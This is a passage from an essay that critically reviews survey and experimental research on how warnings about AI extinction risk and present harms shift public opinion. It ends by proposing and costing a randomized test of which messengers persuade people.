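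The two rounds do not establish this result, though it is plausible, since an attack that has already happened is evidence regardless of what people think of AI executives. Nobody randomly assigned participants to hear the names or the incident, and the people who came in August may have been easier to persuade. Engagious also made other changes to the script, any of which could have helped. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction.

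The July script also cited all three executives, so conservatives may have objected to one of them, to AI companies in general or to the idea of catastrophe. A better comparison would keep the Hugging Face account and change who tells it.

In the July round, people supported all six safety policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation". Campaigners who only want support for such rules may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill them.

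### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics of AI warnings, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in *Scientific American*, argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing, such as reproducing bias. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group saw five headlines with opening lines about extinction, another saw five about present harms and a third saw five about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

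The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Not every experiment used every measure.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
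| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses and adjusted their p-values accordingly. Both results in the top row and the 0.18 below them remained significant. The −0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and disappeared in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In that experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

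The experiments address only part of the critics' objection. A person can rate both kinds of harm 8 out of 10, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Such ratings don't show whether warnings about extinction take up that time and space.

Concern about one harm may spread to others. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, people who read about AI's electricity use became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points on a 200-point scale, although the only harm the text mentioned was to the climate.

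Longer warnings can change opinions too. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 Americans a packet of articles each and asked for their views on AI before and after reading. Most packets described AI neutrally. Some of these used language that made AI sound human, but this made little or no difference. The other packet, labelled "Doomsday", warned of severe harm to society, and its 97 readers changed their views substantially. These readers had passed a comprehension test, so the result is weak evidence about people who only skim a warning.

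Margalit and Raviv found that information about AI can change people's attitudes even when it conflicts with their own experience. They randomly gave more than 1,500 workers a human or an AI "boss" to assign their tasks, and surveyed them in three waves. Having an AI boss affected how well people worked but not whether they wanted AI to help make public decisions. Reading about AI did change their attitudes.

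### Choosing the most compelling message

A message can raise concern and still be poor at getting people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

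Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

The method cannot quite support that conclusion, because it measures only how messages compare with each other. Respondents must pick a least compelling message every time, so some themes must score badly even if all 18 messages work. If a message about jobs would lead 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would lead 9, the extinction message could come last even though it works. People may also be wrong about which messages would move them to act.

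Three messages are also a small sample of any theme. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the mental health theme's average score. Without it, the score would have been about zero, meaning people picked the theme's messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilize the public on AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. They consider the risk of extinction real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But Seismic's earlier surveys had already pointed to worries about jobs and children, and the paper recommends campaigning on those worries to build demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Such a campaign could lose credibility if people concluded that it was hiding its main purpose.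 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was about half as persuasive among people who had seen its instructions.

The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized experiment that Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran in March 2026. The experiment measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. As the research on vaccination showed, it is easier for people to say they are willing to act than to do so.

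### An evening at Harvard

People who hear the full case for extinction risk may react differently from people who read one line of it. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

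*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That 20-point rise exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by just one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Most of the change came from people who had heard less about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

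| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This fits Kumkale and colleagues' finding that a source most influences people with little knowledge and no settled attitude. But new arguments would also most affect people who had not heard them, and Soares supplied both the arguments and his own reputation. The fall among experts is based on data from two people.

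The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. There was no control group, so some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the results overstate the effect. Soares also co-wrote the paper about his own talk, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these limitations.

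### The missing test

None of these experiments gave people the same warning about catastrophic AI from speakers with different interests and then checked weeks later what those people did. Such a test would randomly vary the speaker, who could be the head of an AI company, a researcher who has resigned from one, a university scientist with no industry funding, or a politician from either party. It would separately vary the content, from a bare warning to one with evidence such as METR's findings on the July attack. One group would read the warning with no name on it, and another would read about something else.

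Researchers should not invent quotations for real people, and they may not need to. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. An experiment could truthfully attribute that sentence to Sam Altman of OpenAI for some readers and to Hinton for others. To test a longer text with evidence, researchers would need the speakers to agree to the same script.

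Some participants should read a reassurance instead of a warning, to test whether an AI executive has more influence when he warns and a campaigner has more when he reassures. Brodeur and colleagues' design could have revealed this pattern if their sources had stood to gain something.

A survey a week or two before the experiment would record what participants believed about AI and what they expected each speaker to say. The delay would make these questions less likely to affect how participants read the message. The sample would need enough Democrats, Republicans and independents to compare them, and enough people who say they trust nobody on AI.

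Behaviour is the hardest part to measure. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) measured it within minutes by warning people that AI can be persuasive and then having them talk to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. People can't protect themselves individually from a catastrophe in the same way, so researchers would have to measure political action instead. A month after the message, they could offer participants an easy way to write to their representative, for or against stricter rules, and count the letters.

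Few people write such letters, so the test would have to be large. Suppose 5% of the people who heard from one speaker would write in favour of stricter rules, and 7% of those who heard from another. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed per speaker is:

```
n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200
```

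An experiment with four speakers and a control group would need about 11,000 people. If 30% of participants did not return after a month, researchers would have to start with nearly 16,000. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people, or roughly $8 each. At that price, recruiting 16,000 would cost about $130,000, plus the cost of bringing them back. Comparing the speakers separately among Democrats and Republicans would double the number of participants needed, and testing whether evidence helps one speaker more than another would take about four times as many people.

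Even this test would miss people who skip a message because of the speaker's name. Researchers could let some participants choose from a list of headlines and speakers, and record what they skip.

Campaigners already spend money on messengers without knowing whether the choice of messenger affects what people believe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. View counts don't measure how many viewers believed the messenger. A group like ControlAI could study this by having a creator and a scientist record the same script, showing each version in randomly chosen towns and surveying residents a month later, much as Goldberg and colleagues did with their climate videos.
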